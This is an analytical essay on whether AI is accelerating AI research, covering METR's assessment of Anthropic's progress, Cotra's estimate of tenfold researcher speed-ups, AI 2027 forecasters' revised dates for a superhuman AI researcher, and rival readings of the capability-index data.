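Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

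Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 percent in particular, because the AECI data doesn't show what caused the rise. They have some reasons to do so. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

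Anthropic's estimate was also close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, according to Brinsa. But both estimates draw on much the same internal data, so they are not independent.

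METR also reviewed the August report, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Cotra's tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

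Cotra starts from the premise that capabilities depend on both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply all of the acceleration. If software's share of earlier progress was q on a logarithmic scale, software progress has to become 1 + 1/q times as fast for total progress to double. That is 3 times as fast if software supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times if it supplied two thirds. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

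She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so a is 0.5. This makes the pace of software progress proportional to the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9 to speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 3.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Past growth in staff and chips was just enough to sustain the old pace as ideas got harder to find. Staff numbers can't grow much faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the faster pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold for this reason, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

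The research-output equation shows how sensitive this result is. The table assumes that software used to improve threefold a year and now progresses 2.5 times as fast, and that λ and β are both 1. The columns differ in how far software is already ahead of its old trend.

| Weight of labour (a) | Not ahead yet | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4× | 6× | 9× |
| 1/2 | 6× | 11× | 19× |
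| 1/3 | 16× | 36× | 81× |

Cotra's tenfold figure corresponds to equal weights and a lead of about three months. Nobody outside Anthropic knows either number well, but under all these assumptions AI has to make researchers at least four times as productive, which is already far more than most people had expected by 2026.

Her tenfold refers to speed, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. But tenfold speed is hard to reach, because if the tasks that fill even a tenth of a researcher's time don't speed up, the whole job can't become ten times as fast. Faster coding alone wouldn't be enough. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly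 overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast.

A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with AI that can't yet make major contributions alone. Part of the explanation may be that researchers now do different work. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. AI's contribution could be considerably smaller if hiring or some other change explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks. A rise in experiment compute could be one such change, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

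Cotra notes that her figure matches one from Anthropic's staff, who reported in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The match is weak support for her figure, because the staff estimate comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's staff surveys for their small samples, framing and coarse answer options, and had pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

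### A forecast outside its own range

The speed-up also surprised forecasters who had modeled this feedback. Lifland and colleagues, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone. Attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. In forecasts the group had last updated less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose version was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November 2026. The group estimated that progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

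The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if it could hire the best human researchers in the world. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now think it will probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

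They reached these dates by extrapolating several different quantities:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
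| Extra research speed gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The six dates agree well, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic over the past year or so, and several depend on METR's estimate or on the staff polls. If those data overstate AI's contribution, most of the dates are too early.

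The February date comes from an especially uncertain procedure. The group ran its model many times with randomly drawn parameters, then kept only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, so the forecast rests on combinations of parameters that nobody had considered likely. Those runs might be right, but a result so unlikely under the model also suggests that the model may leave something out. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. Its forecasters looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

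Most of the simple extrapolations extend the recent pace and leave out the feedback from automation, which might accelerate progress further. On the group's view, they should therefore be too slow, though they will be too fast if the recent pace was a temporary burst.

### Other ways to read the break

Other accounts fit the AECI data nearly as well. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with different trend lines. One version has a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, the ratio is 1.69. A jump with no change of slope fits badly, as METR also found.

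The two versions give similar forecasts for next year's index. If the old slope was about 15 points a year, METR's trend adds about 29 points and dprkay's about 25, a difference of about three months of progress at the old pace. But the versions suggest different causes. An unusually large model would produce a jump without any help from AI researchers, leaving only the change of slope to attribute to them.

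METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, which seems to count against such a jump. dprkay still finds the idea hard to give up because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7, which came out at about the same time. If better methods alone explained Mythos, Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.7 with much less compute than its trend implied. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

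nostalgebraist raises a more awkward alternative for METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The slope of the industry's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, but that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, about a year later, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

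This explanation fits the timing well, and METR thinks that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It would also fit the finding about compute if Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without raising the total any faster than before. METR saw figures for the compute used in each part of training, so it could have checked this. Its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted.

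If reinforcement learning caused the break, Anthropic's slope should now hold steady or flatten, just as OpenAI's stopped getting steeper after 2024. If AI doing research caused it, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models improve, and other companies with similar models should speed up too.

OpenAI is the obvious second case to check. Its November report includes an ECI series for its own models, along with measures of the code its researchers change and the experiments they run. Only the ECI measures the goal of this work, which is better models. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public index, OpenAI's trend has been roughly straight since its break in 2024, even though its researchers now use agents heavily.

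Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's report should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of agents about tenfold since July, and the amount of code each changed had risen along with it, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI help had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's models are not far behind, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too.

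We would expect the amount of code to multiply while experiments level off if researchers had run short of compute for experiments. The pattern could also mean that they run fewer but better experiments, or that agents write a lot of code that contributes little. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose the priorities and judge the results. The pattern is evidence against a large speed-up at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may have better internal models or more compute to spare for each researcher. OpenAI's trend is also hard to interpret because the company fixed its pretraining in the same year.

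Ramez Naam, who doubts that agents are as useful inside companies as benchmarks suggest, made a more general objection to self-improvement in 2014. He argued that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to build, so each generation of AI would take longer to design its successor than the last one did. In the research-output equation, this is the claim that r is below 1, because doubling the AI workforce would not be enough to double efficiency again. He also noted that chip companies already use their best computers to design better ones without setting off an intelligence explosion.

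Naam identifies the right condition but doesn't show that AI fails to meet it. The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and chip design has always depended on people for much of the work, so its feedback was only partial. His recent comparison is more relevant to the current dispute. If agents are reliable only on tasks of several minutes, it is hard to see how they could make researchers ten times as fast. Yet researchers can gain a lot from unreliable agents when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, and Naam's data did not include Anthropic. His evidence is a good reason to doubt the tenfold figure, but it doesn't explain the rise in AECI.

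### What is still being extrapolated?

A forecaster who extends a straight line assumes the slope will stay the same. Once AI changes the slope, the forecaster has to assume some other quantity will hold steady, and the past year provides very little evidence about which one.

Lifland and colleagues filtered their model using speed-ups of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The speed-up might now stay at 1.7, as it would if AI's contribution had just levelled off. It might instead rise by another 0.5 every six months, or be multiplied by 1.42 every six months. Or the extra speed, meaning the part above 1, might grow 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7. Only the three growth patterns match both points exactly. The last two columns give the progress in each of the next two years, measured in years at the old pace.

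| What holds steady from now on | Speed-up in November 2027 | Progress in first year | Progress in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up itself | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The amount added every six months | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| The factor it is multiplied by | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| The growth factor of the extra speed | 9.6 | 4.1 | 40 |

The highest forecast is about two and a half times the lowest in the first year and more than twenty times the lowest in the second. A better statistical fit can't show which row is right, because there are only two points and both are guesses. If METR's overall figure were 1.3 instead of 2, AI's share of it would be about 1.2, and there would have been no acceleration between May and November.

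We can't tell from theory which row is right either. While AI is taking over more research tasks, the pace rises whether or not a × r exceeds 1. Once AI has taken over the work it can do, the pace levels off at a higher value if a × r is below 1 and keeps rising if it is above 1. These two paths can look alike for years, so METR's finding that progress has doubled shows at most that AI has started along one of them.

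The group's extrapolations differ in what they hold steady, such as the growth in research skill or in reported speed. These quantities have even shorter records than time horizons. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast from one year of data typically misses by 1.4 times an ordinary yearly surprise after one year and by 2.4 times after two. The formula assumes that the underlying process doesn't change, which is in question here.

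The next few models will narrow the range of forecasts if the index can still measure them. An AECI rise of about 29 points over the coming year would favour a single break, while a much larger rise, or a second break at OpenAI, would favour continuing feedback. But as METR warns, scores on the AECI benchmarks are nearing their maximum, and the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks. If AI begins to accelerate its own development, progress may be hardest to measure during the months when the forecasts differ most.
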